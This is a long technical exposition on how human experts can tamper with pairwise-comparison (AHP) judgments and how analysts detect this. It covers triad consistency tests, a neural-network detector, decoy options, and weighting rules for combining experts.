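Consistent triads occur often on Saaty's scale. Of the 4,913 triads the scale allows, 85 are consistent, so a matrix of nine options filled in at random has on average one or two consistent triads among its 84. Honest answers should produce more, because they at least roughly agree with one another.

Quotients can also repeat without matching the direct comparison. Dividing row A by row D in the matrix of the four bids gives 6, 8, 8 and 6. A checker who looks for any repeated value would flag the 8s, although no triad in that matrix is consistent. It is better to count only the columns that match the direct comparison.

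### Why the row test flags the most careful expert

In a consistent matrix, $a_{ik}/a_{jk} = w_i/w_j$ in every column, so all the rows are proportional. The test therefore flags more pairs when an honest expert makes fewer mistakes. If the four bids had weights in the proportion 8 : 4 : 2 : 1 and the expert judged every pair correctly, the test would flag all six pairs as signs that someone had promoted A over B, C and D, B over C and D, and C over D.

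One can reduce this problem by checking whether the consistent triads are concentrated around one pair of options while the rest of the matrix is inconsistent. In the example with the row procedure, the two triads that contain options 2 and 3 are perfectly consistent, and in each of the other two the direct and indirect comparisons differ by a factor of 2.81. An honest expert is unlikely to be perfectly consistent on one pair and inconsistent everywhere else. But if the honest answers were already consistent, copying a row does not create this pattern.

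The test also can't distinguish the copied row from the original. Suppose the tamperer tries to weaken a rival by replacing its answers with the favourite's answers divided by 1.2. The two rows are again proportional, and the test wrongly flags the favourite's answers as altered.

The test cannot detect rescaling, because rescaling multiplies all the quotients of two rows by the same factor. In the honest matrix of the four bids, dividing row D by row A gives 1/6, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/6. After the tamperer multiplies D's worth by 12, the quotients are 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and the repeats fall in the same columns.

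The matrix procedure, which can alter any answer, leaves exact consistency only in triads where all three answers are false. The matrix it produced above nearly fails the row test because the one honest answer involved, between options 2 and 4, happened to be within one per cent of the calculated value. Strada and Kułakowski say this procedure is harder to detect and leave its detection to machine learning.

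### A neural network trained on false matrices

*Detection of Decision-Making Manipulation in the Pairwise Comparison Method* follows that suggestion. It uses a convolutional neural network, a type of program common in image recognition. The network applies small filters to neighbouring cells of the matrix, and training adjusts the filters until the network separates matrices labelled honest from those labelled tampered.

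The researchers generated honest matrices from random weights, with random errors of up to a factor of 2, and then tampered with a copy of each one to promote a randomly chosen option over the top-ranked one. They did this in three ways:

- **Flat row** ("naive"): the promoted option beats every other option by the same large factor, equal to the number of options.
- **Copied row** ("basic"): the promoted option gets all the top option's answers, multiplied by a random factor between 1.1 and 5.
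- **Part-copied row** ("advanced"): the tamperer copies in the same way but stops as soon as the promoted option is ahead.

*Detection of Decision-Making Manipulation in the Pairwise Comparison Method* uses 420,000 matrices, with 10,000 honest and 10,000 tampered ones for each kind of tampering and each size from three to nine options. For each kind of tampering, the paper trains a separate network on 80 per cent of the matrices for that kind and tests the network on the rest. It reports that the networks classified between 88 and 100 per cent of the test matrices correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

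The network's accuracy depended heavily on its input. Feeding it the matrices themselves gave unacceptable results. The error matrix worked for flat rows but gave only about 65 per cent accuracy for copied rows. The researchers finally used a map of all the triads, a cube in which the cell $(i, j, k)$ holds the Peláez-Lamata value of that triad. The preprint of the study, *Detection of decision-making manipulation in the pairwise comparisons method* (Strada, Ernst and colleagues, 2024), compares these last two inputs for five to nine options. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications.

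| Options | Flat row, error matrix | Flat row, triad map | Copied row, error matrix | Copied row, triad map | Part-copied row, error matrix | Part-copied row, triad map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89 | 89 | 86 | 99 | 79 | 93 |
| 6 | 95 | 96 | 77 | 99 | 80 | 93 |
| 7 | 98 | 98 | 68 | about 100 | 82 | 92 |
| 8 | 99 | 99 | 67 | about 100 | 83 | 92 |
| 9 | about 100 | about 100 | 58 | 99 | 82 | 90 |

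### What the triad map shows

Some signs of tampering appear only when we compare more than two values at once. For copied rows, we can work out what those signs are.

If the tamperer copies the whole row, the promoted option's row is exactly $\alpha$ times the top option's row, where $\alpha$ is the factor used. All $n-2$ triads that contain both options are then perfectly consistent, and they form a line of zeros in the cube. With nine options, that is only 7 of the 84 triads, so they have little effect on an average. The expected GCI falls by about 8 per cent, while the GCIs of equally careful honest experts typically vary by about 27 per cent around their mean if the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale.

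Tampering also leaves a mark in the error matrix. Since the two rows are proportional, the promoted option's weight is $\alpha$ times the top option's. Dividing the answers by the weight ratios cancels $\alpha$, so the two options have identical rows in the error matrix. A small filter can detect a line of zeros wherever it is, but it covers only neighbouring cells, so it cannot directly compare two rows that are far apart. This probably explains why the success rate with the error matrix falls from 86 to 58 per cent as the matrix grows.

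The study gives a different reason for using the map: dishonest experts alter answers "on the fly" and so contradict themselves locally. That may be true of people under time pressure, but in the simulated copied rows the clue is a group of triads that agree too well.

The result for copied rows is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated tamperers don't round their answers. In such data, a short program that searches for a pair of options whose triads are all exactly consistent would find every copied row and flag practically no honest matrix with five or more options. Rounding would break the pattern. Suppose the rival beats three other options by 2, 3 and 5, and the tamperer copies these answers with a factor of 1.5. Rounded to Saaty's scale, the false answers might be 3, 5 and 8, with 2 for the direct comparison. The quotients are 1.5, 1.67 and 1.6, and none equals 2. A network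 trained on rounded answers might still learn to recognise near-matches, but the published rates don't measure how well.

More training can't help the network detect rescaling, because rescaling doesn't change any triad's ratio and so doesn't change the map. The honest matrix of the four bids and the version in which D wins give the network the same input, so it must classify them the same way.

### The trial with holiday destinations

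The researchers also tried the flat-row network on the two surveys mentioned earlier, in which people compared holiday destinations first sincerely and then to promote a chosen one. For the second survey, the researchers suggested that winning the direct comparisons would improve the destination's final score.

According to the study, the network recognised the altered answers very well but also flagged a noticeable number of sincere ones. Several respondents clearly preferred one country, and their honest answers resembled a flat row. The study gives no counts for either result. The instructions also pointed respondents towards the pattern the network had learned, so the trial shows that people can produce flat rows when prompted, but not how someone trying to avoid notice would answer.

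The triads explain the false alarms. Suppose a traveller loves Italy and rates it 9 times as high as Spain and 9 times as high as Portugal, but also rates Spain 3 times as high as Portugal. The first and third ratings imply that Italy should be rated 27 times as high as Portugal, but the scale stops at 9. The triad is therefore inconsistent by a factor of 3, which is the rating of Spain against Portugal. The same happens in every triad that contains the favourite.

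The size of the advantage cancels out. If the traveller had rated Italy only 2 times as high as each of the others, the triad would still be inconsistent by a factor of 3. So if the network in the trial used the triad map, it could not have reacted to the strength of a preference, only to the favourite having the same advantage over everything else. Someone who knows what they want and doesn't care much about the rest would naturally answer that way.

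The study recommends that whoever runs the session ask the expert whether each flagged preference is sincere. A dishonest expert will also say yes, so the answer matters less than the reasons, which a sincere expert should be able to give.

### How many flags are right

As with a low score, the chance that a flagged matrix is false depends partly on how common tampering is. Take a detector that classifies 93 per cent of honest matrices and 93 per cent of tampered ones correctly, about the rate for part-copied rows. Suppose 5 per cent of matrices are tampered with. Of 1,000 matrices:

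| | Tampered | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 46.5 | 66.5 | 113 |
| Not flagged | 3.5 | 883.5 | 887 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only about four in ten of the flags (46.5 of 113) are right. That share would be 12 per cent if 1 per cent of matrices were false, and 77 per cent if 20 per cent were.

The study mentions that a supervisor could automatically exclude suspicious data. If 5 per cent of matrices were tampered with, this would exclude more honest matrices than false ones. But only 3.5 of the 887 unflagged matrices, or 0.4 per cent, would be false.

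These figures assume that tamperers use the methods in the training data. If half of them rescale instead, the detector flags only 7 per cent of the rescaled matrices, the same rate as for honest experts. In that case, about 27 per cent of flagged matrices have been tampered with, as have 2.8 per cent of unflagged ones.

The two kinds of error are also not equally common. *Detection of Decision-Making Manipulation in the Pairwise Comparison Method* gives the following counts from 4,000 test matrices per size:

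| Options | Flat row: honest flagged | Flat row: tampered missed | Copied row: honest flagged | Copied row: tampered missed | Part-copied row: honest flagged | Part-copied row: tampered missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86 | 354 | 0 | 40 | 235 | 48 |
| 6 | 166 | 21 | 1 | 16 | 179 | 51 |
| 7 | 72 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 148 | 76 |
| 8 | 29 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 146 | 57 |
| 9 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 138 | 53 |

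Assuming half of the test matrices were honest, as in the full set, the network for part-copied rows flagged 11.8 per cent of honest matrices with five options and missed 2.4 per cent of the tampered ones. If 5 per cent of matrices were tampered with, about 30 per cent of its flags would be right. The network for copied rows flagged one honest matrix in 10,000, so almost all of its flags would be right.

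A checker doesn't know in advance which kind of tampering to look for, so would have to run all three networks. With five options, between 12 and 16 per cent of honest matrices would be flagged by at least one network, depending on how much the networks' false alarms overlap.

All these rates come from simulated honest experts, none of whom has a favourite, as the travellers did with Italy. If the detector with 93 per cent accuracy flagged one honest respondent in five, and the rate of tampering stayed the same, only about 20 per cent of its flags would be right. Anyone who wants to use such a network should first test it on matrices from people who answered the same kind of question and had no reason to cheat, and count how many it flags.

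### Promoting an option that loses the direct comparison

The expert Oletsky describes, who wanted option 2 to win without saying it beats option 1, could stay within Saaty's limit with only three options because the scale had small steps. In *Some Ways of Counteracting Possible Manipulations Within the AHP*, Oletsky and Dosyn work out the same trick on Saaty's scale, where the tamperer needs extra options that have no chance of winning. They call these "technical alternatives", here called decoys for short.

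The expert says that option 1 is 2 times as good as every other option, that the decoys are equal, and that option 2 beats each decoy by some larger factor. Oletsky and Dosyn calculated the cases with three and six options. The same calculation for four and five fills in the table, which shows the smallest factor on the scale that puts option 2 first:

| Options | Decoys | Option 2 against each decoy | CR | Koczkodaj index |
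|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.055 | 0.750 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.023 | 0.667 |

The matrix is far too inconsistent to pass Saaty's rule with one decoy, but it passes comfortably with four, and option 2 wins by 0.2825 to 0.2801. Each added decoy is another option that option 2 beats by a large margin, so the individual margins can be smaller.

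One way to detect this trick is to look for an order violation, a pair in which the expert prefers one option but the weights favour the other. Oletsky and Dosyn call this a telltale sign of manipulation but acknowledge that it may be accidental. Order violations also occur in honest matrices. *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual methods of deriving weights frequently violate the expert's stated order even when weights that respect it exist. The earlier example in which an expert preferred A to B but the weights favoured B has the same form, with three equal options serving as decoys.

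If a matrix is within Koczkodaj's inconsistency limit of 1/3, its geometric-mean weights can't reverse a stated preference of 2 or more. The smallest preference above equality on Saaty's scale is 2, so tampering that makes the weights reverse a stated preference always breaks the limit. Many matrices filled in honestly break it too.

A more specific check is to leave out options and see whether the winner changes. If the checker removes any one of the four decoys from the six-option matrix, option 1 wins by 0.325 to 0.306. When the winner depends on how many options with no chance of winning are on the list, it is reasonable to ask who added them. Oletsky and Dosyn note that the organisers, and not only the expert, can add decoys, in which case the expert may be honest.

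The reversal counts that Bose uses would also reflect the conflict. Taken alone, each of the four triads that contain options 1 and 2 ranks option 1 first, contrary to the ranking from the full matrix. But Bose trained his classifier to separate consistent matrices from inconsistent ones, so its output doesn't show whether the judgments were honest.

### Correcting a suspected promotion

Oletsky and Dosyn also consider what software should do about an order violation when nobody can consult the expert. Ordinary consistency repair would hide the violation, as in Oletsky's example, so they modify the repair by giving each answer a trust coefficient that determines how closely the corrected matrix must follow that answer. They then try several rules for setting the coefficients.

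One rule gives more trust to the direct comparison that the weights contradict. Another gives less trust to the answer that fits the weights worst. In the three-option example, both rules put option 1 back in first place. In the six-option example, they produce opposite winners:

| Rule | Trust in the answer that option 1 beats option 2 | Weight of option 1 | Weight of option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
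| No correction | 1 | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| Less trust in the worst-fitting answer | 0.75 | 0.253 | 0.298 |
| More trust in the contradicted answer | 1.25 | 0.286 | 0.265 |

The worst-fitting answer here is that option 1 is 2 times as good as option 2. The other 14 answers are perfectly consistent with one another and imply that option 2 is 1.5 times as good as option 1. If the expert is honest, the worst-fitting answer is probably a slip, and option 2 should win. If the expert is promoting option 2, the four answers about the decoys are inflated, and option 1 should win. The software has to assume one of these explanations to choose a rule, so it can't use the result as evidence of tampering.

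Oletsky and Dosyn accept that always trusting the direct comparison is too strict when the violation is accidental, and that this approach has problems when there are several violations or the preferences form a cycle. They also propose a rule that treats options 1 and 2 as a group, then compares the group with the decoys. This rule puts option 1 first, with 0.291 against 0.206, but it depends on two more settings, and they report poor results with the neutral values.

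### Work since 2024

The Kraków researchers study tampering in a project called SODA (Security of Decision Analysis). According to its *About* page, the project aims to identify suspicious situations, but it is hard to tell a dishonest expert from one who is "merely imprecise". Neither the project's *Publications* page nor AGH's list of Kułakowski's work, which runs into 2026, includes a newer detector for a single matrix. The *Publications* page lists a doctoral thesis by Strada on manipulation, with the defence planned for 2025. The group's other detection method, by Kułakowski and colleagues, needs several experts.

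The SODA Project's *Open Data* page has a set of tampered matrices and the Python script that generated them. An analyst could use the script to round the answers to Saaty's scale, add honest experts who have favourites, and include rescaled matrices among the tampered ones. The first two changes would show how far the published rates fall under more realistic conditions. A network that uses the triad map should do no better than guessing on the rescaled matrices.

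## Comparing experts and arranging the session

An expert who rescales an honest matrix leaves no trace in it, but other experts who judged the same options may disagree with the false ranking. An analyst can compare the experts with one another, as well as checking each for contradictions, when they have all answered the same questions. The organizer can also arrange the session so that false answers are harder to keep consistent.

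### How an analyst combines several experts

The usual way to combine matrices is to take the geometric mean of the experts' answers to each question. If expert $q$ gives the answer $a_{ij}^{(q)}$ and has a share $r_q$ of the say, with the shares summing to 1, the group's answer is

$$g_{ij} = \prod_{q}\left(a_{ij}^{(q)}\right)^{r_q}.$$

The arithmetic mean would break the reciprocal rule. If one expert says that A is 2 times B and another says 1/2, the arithmetic mean is 1.25 for A against B and also 1.25 for B against A. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

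Alternatively, the analyst derives each expert's weights first, takes the geometric mean of those, and scales the result to sum to 1. If the weights come from the geometric mean method, this gives the same answer as combining the matrices, because the two approaches multiply the same numbers in different orders. With eigenvector weights, the results can differ. For that case, Kułakowski and Szybowski (2024), in *My part is bigger than yours*, report an argument for combining weights: if every expert's weights put one option above another, the group's weights do too. Combining the matrices does not guarantee this.

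Combining experts' matrices also averages out their contradictions. If $k$ experts make independent errors of the same size, the expected GCI of the group matrix is $1/k$ of a single expert's. Twenty such experts, each with a CR at Saaty's limit of 0.1, would produce a group matrix with a CR of about 0.005. A low score on a group matrix is therefore weak evidence that the individual experts were consistent, and a checker should ask for their matrices.

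Tsyganok, Olenko and colleagues (2024), in *Determining adequate consistency levels for aggregation of expert estimates*, ask how consistent a matrix should be before it goes into the average. They take five options with known weights, change every comparison by up to a given percentage, and use a search algorithm to find the largest resulting error in the weights and the lowest consistency. On their index, where 1 is perfect, an analyst who tolerates a 10 per cent error in the weights should require 0.94, and one who tolerates 50 per cent should require 0.76. Unlike Saaty's threshold, theirs depends on how much error the analyst tolerates. But the search finds the largest error and the lowest consistency separately, so a matrix above the threshold may still have a larger error than the analyst tolerates.

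### Six honest experts and two newcomers

*Resilient heuristic aggregation of judgments in the pairwise comparisons method* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes two rules for reducing the influence of suspicious experts. Their preprint from a year earlier also sets out the rules and illustrates them with four options and eight experts. The first six experts all prefer option 1. A dishonest organiser then adds experts 7 and 8, who lobby for option 2.

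| Expert | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | CI | Koczkodaj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.314 | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.0101 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.410 | 0.286 | 0.171 | 0.133 | 0.0152 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.357 | 0.324 | 0.176 | 0.144 | 0.0026 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.363 | 0.311 | 0.172 | 0.155 | 0.0088 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.361 | 0.312 | 0.182 | 0.146 | 0.0135 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.371 | 0.297 | 0.175 | 0.156 | 0.0049 | 0.31 |
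| 7 | 0.090 | 0.469 | 0.224 | 0.217 | 0.0528 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.402 | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.0519 | 0.74 |

The preprint mistakenly repeats expert 7's weights for expert 8. The row above gives the weights calculated from expert 8's matrix. The error affects only the printed line, since the preprint's group ranking matches the correct weights.

When all experts count equally, the six honest ones give option 1 a weight of 0.369 and option 2 a weight of 0.307. Adding the two newcomers puts option 2 ahead, 0.351 to 0.279. Either newcomer alone would have been enough to change the winner, because the honest experts prefer option 1 only slightly and the newcomers prefer option 2 by factors of 5.2 and 3.6. The group matrix of all eight has a CR of about 0.003, so the split doesn't show in its score.

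No acceptance threshold singles out the newcomers either. Both have a CR of about 0.06, which passes Saaty's rule. Both fail Koczkodaj's limit of 1/3, but so do four of the six honest experts. The newcomers stand out only when compared with the rest of the panel, as each has a CI more than three times that of the least consistent honest expert.

### Less say for experts far from the group

The first rule reduces the say of experts whose weights are far from the group's. The analyst computes the group's weights with equal shares and measures each expert's distance from them, for example by adding up the absolute differences:

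$$d_i = \sum_k \left| w_i(k) - w(k) \right|.$$

The closest expert gets a score of $h$, the furthest a score of $l$, and the others get scores on the straight line between:

$$f(d_i) = h - (h-l)\,\frac{d_i - d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}, \qquad r_i = \frac{f(d_i)}{\sum_j f(d_j)}.$$

In the example, Kułakowski and colleagues set $h$ to 5 and $l$ to 1, which treats the closest expert as strongly more credible than the furthest. The newcomers' distances are 0.40 and 0.36, and the honest experts' distances are between 0.13 and 0.24.

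The second rule uses inconsistency instead of distance. Each expert's deviation is the expert's own index minus the panel's average:

$$d_i = I(C_i) - \frac1k\sum_j I(C_j).$$

This time it matters whether an expert's index is above or below the average, because an unusually high index counts against the expert and a low one counts in the expert's favour. The analyst compares the credibility of the most consistent expert, the one nearest the average and the least consistent one in a small matrix, and derives a score for each. Two straight lines through these scores give the scores of the other experts. In the example, the average CI is 0.020, and the three scores are 0.603 for expert 3, 0.315 for expert 2 and 0.082 for expert 7.

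A mixed rule combines the two shares:

$$r_i = \beta\, r_i^{\text{distance}} + (1-\beta)\, r_i^{\text{inconsistency}}, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

The table gives each expert's share of the say, in per cent. Equal shares would be 12.5.

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | 16.6 | 11.2 | 16.5 | 15.9 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Inconsistency rule | 15.0 | 10.9 | 20.9 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 19.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

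All three rules put option 1 back in first place. The weights here are scaled to sum to 1:

| Shares | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six honest experts only | 0.369 | 0.307 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| All eight, equal | 0.279 | 0.351 | 0.202 | 0.168 |
| Distance rule | 0.335 | 0.324 | 0.186 | 0.156 |
| Inconsistency rule | 0.345 | 0.319 | 0.182 | 0.154 |
| Mixed rule, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.322 | 0.184 | 0.155 |

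The second rule would therefore have caught both newcomers. Whether the first works depends on the ratio of $h$ to $l$. A ratio of 4 also restores option 1, but with a ratio of 3 the newcomers keep too much weight and option 2 wins. Someone has to choose that ratio, and the organiser in this example is dishonest.

Kułakowski and colleagues worry about a milder version of this problem, in which the people who judge credibility favour colleagues they like. They suggest fixing the ratios in advance, for example at 5 to 1 for the first rule or 9 to 4 to 1 for the second.

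### Are liars less consistent?

The second rule needs liars to contradict themselves more than honest experts do. The newcomers' matrices fit this premise because Kułakowski and colleagues invented them that way. Suppose instead that experts 7 and 8 are as careful as expert 3 and rescale their honest answers to reach the same false weights. The weights in the two newcomers' rows stay as they are, and both CIs fall to 0.0026. The average CI drops to 0.0075, expert 4 becomes the one nearest the average, and the same three credibility scores give these results:

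| Shares | Newcomers' share of the say | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 0.279 | 0.351 |
| Distance rule | 9% | 0.335 | 0.324 |
| Inconsistency rule | 39% | 0.233 | 0.374 |
| Mixed rule, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 24% | 0.281 | 0.350 |

The inconsistency rule now gives the liars larger shares, which makes the result worse than equal shares would. The mixed rule does no better than a plain average, because the effects of its two halves cancel out. The distance rule still works, because rescaling changes the weights.

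Kułakowski and colleagues rest this premise on conditions such as little time and no advance sight of the options. These conditions do make it hard to lie by working backwards from a target ranking, because the liar has to know all the options and remember or calculate the earlier answers.

The conditions are less effective against a simpler lie. An expert who wants to promote one option can triple every honest answer about it and answer everything else sincerely. This rescaling requires no memory or preparation and very little time, and it works whatever the order of the questions. The scale limits it somewhat, because an honest 4 would become 12 and the form stops at 9.

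If these conditions aren't met, as when experts fill in a questionnaire at home, even a liar who works backwards has no difficulty passing. The rule then catches only careless exaggeration, and it penalizes honest experts who find the comparisons hard.

Another argument for the rule is that consistent people are more accurate. Research on probability judgements, where coherence means obeying the laws of probability, gives this some support. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, tested poker novices, occasional players and experts on poker probabilities and on an equivalent urn task. More coherent people were more accurate, both between the groups and across individuals. Earlier studies found no such link, but a model in which people estimate probabilities from small mental samples fits both results. Ho,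 Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, also cite recent evidence that coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, and built a questionnaire to measure coherence separately.

*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* comes closest to the present problem. It reports an experiment on giving more weight to coherent judges when they state ratios between probabilities, and notes that earlier work had found such weighting beneficial. All this research concerns people who are trying to be right. It supports the second rule as a way to favour careful experts, but an expert who is trying to mislead can deliberately give coherent judgments.

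### What the simulations tested

Kułakowski and colleagues tested the rules on 4,000 simulated panels of 20 experts. They drew 100 sets of true weights for five, six or seven options. To simulate each expert's answers, they multiplied the ratios of these weights by random factors between $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$, using 40 values of $\alpha$ from 1.1 to 5.

A grafter then wants the runner-up to win, and bribes the leader's strongest supporters one at a time until the runner-up is ahead. Each bribed expert rates the runner-up 9 times as high as every other option and the leader 1/9 as high as every other option. In the preprint's example with four experts and five options, one bribe lowers the leader's weight from 0.43 to 0.22 and raises the runner-up's from 0.24 to 0.37. In the full simulation, the attack always succeeded, usually with one to three bribes.

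The analyst then applies each rule. The table covers panels whose average CI before the attack was at most 0.1. The last row comes from a second experiment, which applied the rules to panels where nobody cheated.

| | Distance rule | Inconsistency rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original winner restored | 89% | 85% | 88% |
| Whole ranking restored | 86% | 83% | 86% |
| Honest panel's ranking left unchanged | 92% | 94% | 95% |

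All three rules did worse on less consistent panels. For panels with hardly any inconsistency, the distance rule succeeded in about 95 per cent of cases and the inconsistency rule in about 88.

The bribed matrices cannot be consistent. Suppose the other options are all equal. The bribed expert rates the promoted option 9 times each of them and each of them 9 times the leader, so consistency would require rating the promoted option 81 times the leader. The expert rates it 9 times the leader. The matrix is therefore consistent except for one answer that is nine times too low, and like the single 9 among equals, it has a CI above 0.1 for five to seven options. Differences among the other options can only raise the CI. In the example with four experts, the bribe raises the first expert's CI from about 0.08 to 0.25.

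Every bribed expert therefore had a CI above 0.1, which is higher than the average of every panel in the table. The simulation tested the inconsistency rule only on bribed experts who were inconsistent, as the rule assumes, so the 85 per cent result doesn't show how the rule would perform on consistent ones. The 89 per cent for the distance rule is more informative, but it also comes from extreme answers, which put the bribed experts as far from the group as the scale allows.

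The last row of the table shows the harm each rule does when nobody has cheated. The distance rule always gives the furthest expert a fifth of the closest one's score, even if the whole panel nearly agrees, so it can reorder the options for no reason. If failing to restore a ranking is as bad as needlessly changing one, the mixed rule does more good than harm when more than about 5 per cent of panels contain this kind of tampering, and the distance rule when more than about 9 per cent do. Kułakowski and colleagues leave the choice to whoever runs the decision process, and recommend adding more tests of different kinds.

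### The honest dissenter and the corrupt majority

The distance rule treats disagreement as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. Suppose experts 7 and 8 are sincere and have noticed a serious fault in option 1 that the others missed. Their matrices would look the same as if they were dishonest, and the rule would cut their combined weight from 25 to 9 per cent. Hnatiienko warns against ignoring dissenters because the person excluded may be the specialist who understood the problem best.

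If most of the experts are corrupt, the distance rule reduces the honest experts' influence. Suppose a panel has five liars and three honest experts, and each group agrees among itself. The group's weights will normally lie closer to the larger camp, so each liar gets a score of 5 and each honest expert a score of 1. The liars' share rises from 62.5 per cent to 25/28, or 89 per cent. Hnatiienko also notes that organisers sometimes pick the "right" experts to get an agreed result, and the distance rule would detect nothing in a panel chosen that way.

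The distances are still useful despite both objections. They show which experts are far from the rest and could be asked for their reasons. An expert's answer may expose a fault in an option or show that the expert has no argument. The rule changes the ranking without anyone asking for those reasons.

### When honesty is the best strategy

It would be better if experts had no incentive to lie. *Strategic manipulation in group decisions with pairwise comparisons* (Sasaki, 2023) treats the panel as a game in which each expert chooses which comparisons to submit and cares about the group's result. A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any other, whatever the rest of the panel does. Sasaki proves that submitting truthful comparisons is dominant only in very limited situations. Often it is weakly dominated, meaning that some other set of answers never does worse and sometimes does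 better.

A case with two options shows how this happens. Suppose an expert believes that A is 2 times B and only wants A to win. Answering 9 instead of 2 always raises A's weight in the group's result, so it can never make A lose and sometimes makes A win. An expert who only wants the group to reach the right ratio may also have a reason to lie. If the other expert on a panel of two says that the options are equal, the group's answer is the square root of the first expert's, so the first expert must answer 4 to bring it to 2. With two options there is no triad, so no index can detect either lie.

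Voting has the same weakness. Vaish, Misra and colleagues show that any rule for choosing a winner from voters' pairwise preferences can in principle be manipulated if every option can win under some set of votes. No way of combining the matrices is likely to remove the problem entirely.

### Peers who judge their own shares

The incentive is strongest when the experts are themselves the options. Kułakowski and Szybowski consider a team that has to divide a reward, for instance the authors of a paper. Each member compares everyone's contribution in pairs, and a member who contributed more gets more say, on the grounds that this person knows the work better. The shares of the reward therefore have to equal the shares of the say. If column $j$ of a table $W$ holds member $j$'s weights, the arithmetic version of the method looks for

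$$W p = p, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

This always has exactly one positive solution. One can find it by starting with any shares that sum to 1 and repeatedly multiplying by $W$ until they converge. There is also a geometric version, but simple iteration sometimes fails to converge for it.

In one of their examples, members 1 and 5 of a team of five each rate the other 9 times as high as everybody else, including themselves. The other three rate everyone equally. The paper gives members 1 and 5 a share of 0.226 each in the arithmetic version, but it enters the three neutral columns as ones instead of fifths, which gives those members too much influence. With each column summing to 1, the equations give:

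| | Each of the two allies | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal say | 0.274 | 0.151 |
| Arithmetic mean, say tied to share | 0.317 | 0.122 |
| Geometric mean, equal say | 0.254 | 0.164 |
| Geometric mean, say tied to share | 0.275 | 0.150 |

The two allies end up with 63 per cent of the reward in the arithmetic version, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split. Tying each expert's influence to their share of the reward strengthens the alliance, because an ally with a larger share has more influence when praising the other. All five matrices are perfectly consistent, so an inconsistency index would not reveal the alliance.

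If all five members instead praise one another in a ring, the effects cancel and everyone gets a fifth. Kułakowski and Szybowski leave the method's resistance to manipulation for later research.

### Order, time and contact

A score is more informative when the session makes consistent lying difficult without making honest answers worse. The evidence for the usual precautions varies.

Asking the questions in random order does little harm, since the order made no difference to the students' inconsistency in the Budapest experiment. Csató and Bozóki describe a balanced order, in which every option appears regularly throughout the session and comes first about as often as second. They also describe sequences for up to six options, designed so that whenever the expert stops, the answers given so far produce weights that are, on average, as close as possible to those from a full matrix. An experiment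 confirmed this advantage. An organiser can keep such a sequence unpredictable by drawing lots to decide which option takes which place in it. This stops an expert from preparing answers in advance, but not from tripling each answer as it is given.

Keeping the options secret until the session starts has a similar purpose, but it is often impossible. For example, experts who judge bids for a contract have usually read the bids beforehand.

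The case for a time limit is weaker. Kułakowski and colleagues assume that haste makes liars contradict themselves, but they also list time pressure as a cause of inconsistency in honest people's answers. A limit helps only if it raises liars' inconsistency scores more than everyone else's, and their simulations don't include time limits. An organiser who sets a limit should at least compare scores only among people who had the same limit.

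Forbidding contact between experts keeps their opinions independent, which the distance rule requires if agreement is to count as evidence. But Hnatiienko points out that an expert who hears the others may understand the problem better and drop a mistaken judgement. Open meetings also distort opinions, however, since people who speak in front of colleagues or superiors tend to look for a compromise. One solution is to collect a first set of matrices from the experts separately, keep it on file, and then let them talk, so that the checker can see who changed which answers.

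Publishing the group's result between rounds can also reveal individual answers. Brunelli, in *A study on the anonymity of pairwise comparisons in group decision making*, considers an expert who tries to infer the others' comparisons from the group's and their own. With two experts and equal shares, the other's answer is exactly $g_{ij}^2/a_{ij}$, where $g_{ij}$ is the group's answer and $a_{ij}$ is the expert's own. With three, suppose the group's answer is 4 and the expert's own is 2. The other two answers must multiply to $4^3/2 = 32$, and since neither can exceed 9, both lie between 3.6 and 9. If they are whole numbers, they must be 4 and 8. A dishonest expert could use this to work out how much to exaggerate in the next round. Showing the group's comparisons only after the last round prevents this.

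### Following the score and adding known answers

The organiser can also record the score after every answer, as in the summer-house example. Csató and Bozóki note that if the missing comparisons are filled in to make CI as small as possible, CI cannot fall as new answers arrive. A session that has exceeded the limit for the full matrix therefore cannot get back under it unless the expert revises an answer. CR with the random index for incomplete matrices can fall, because that index grows as the expert makes more comparisons. The record may also show that the contradictions arose in questions about one option.

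The record is useful only if the expert can't see it. An expert who watches the score can adjust each answer until the score looks right, and the final score then reflects those adjustments. Methods that prevent contradictions altogether make the score uninformative, because it is zero for everyone. *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (2025), for example, guarantees a consistent result and saves the expert effort by reducing the questionnaire for $m$ options from $m(m-1)/2$ parameters to $m$.

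Repeating a few questions later in the session, in a different order, gives a check that doesn't depend on triads. Hnatiienko counts stable answers to repeated questions among the basic requirements for an expert. A liar who always distorts answers by the same factor would pass this check, but one who improvises might fail it.

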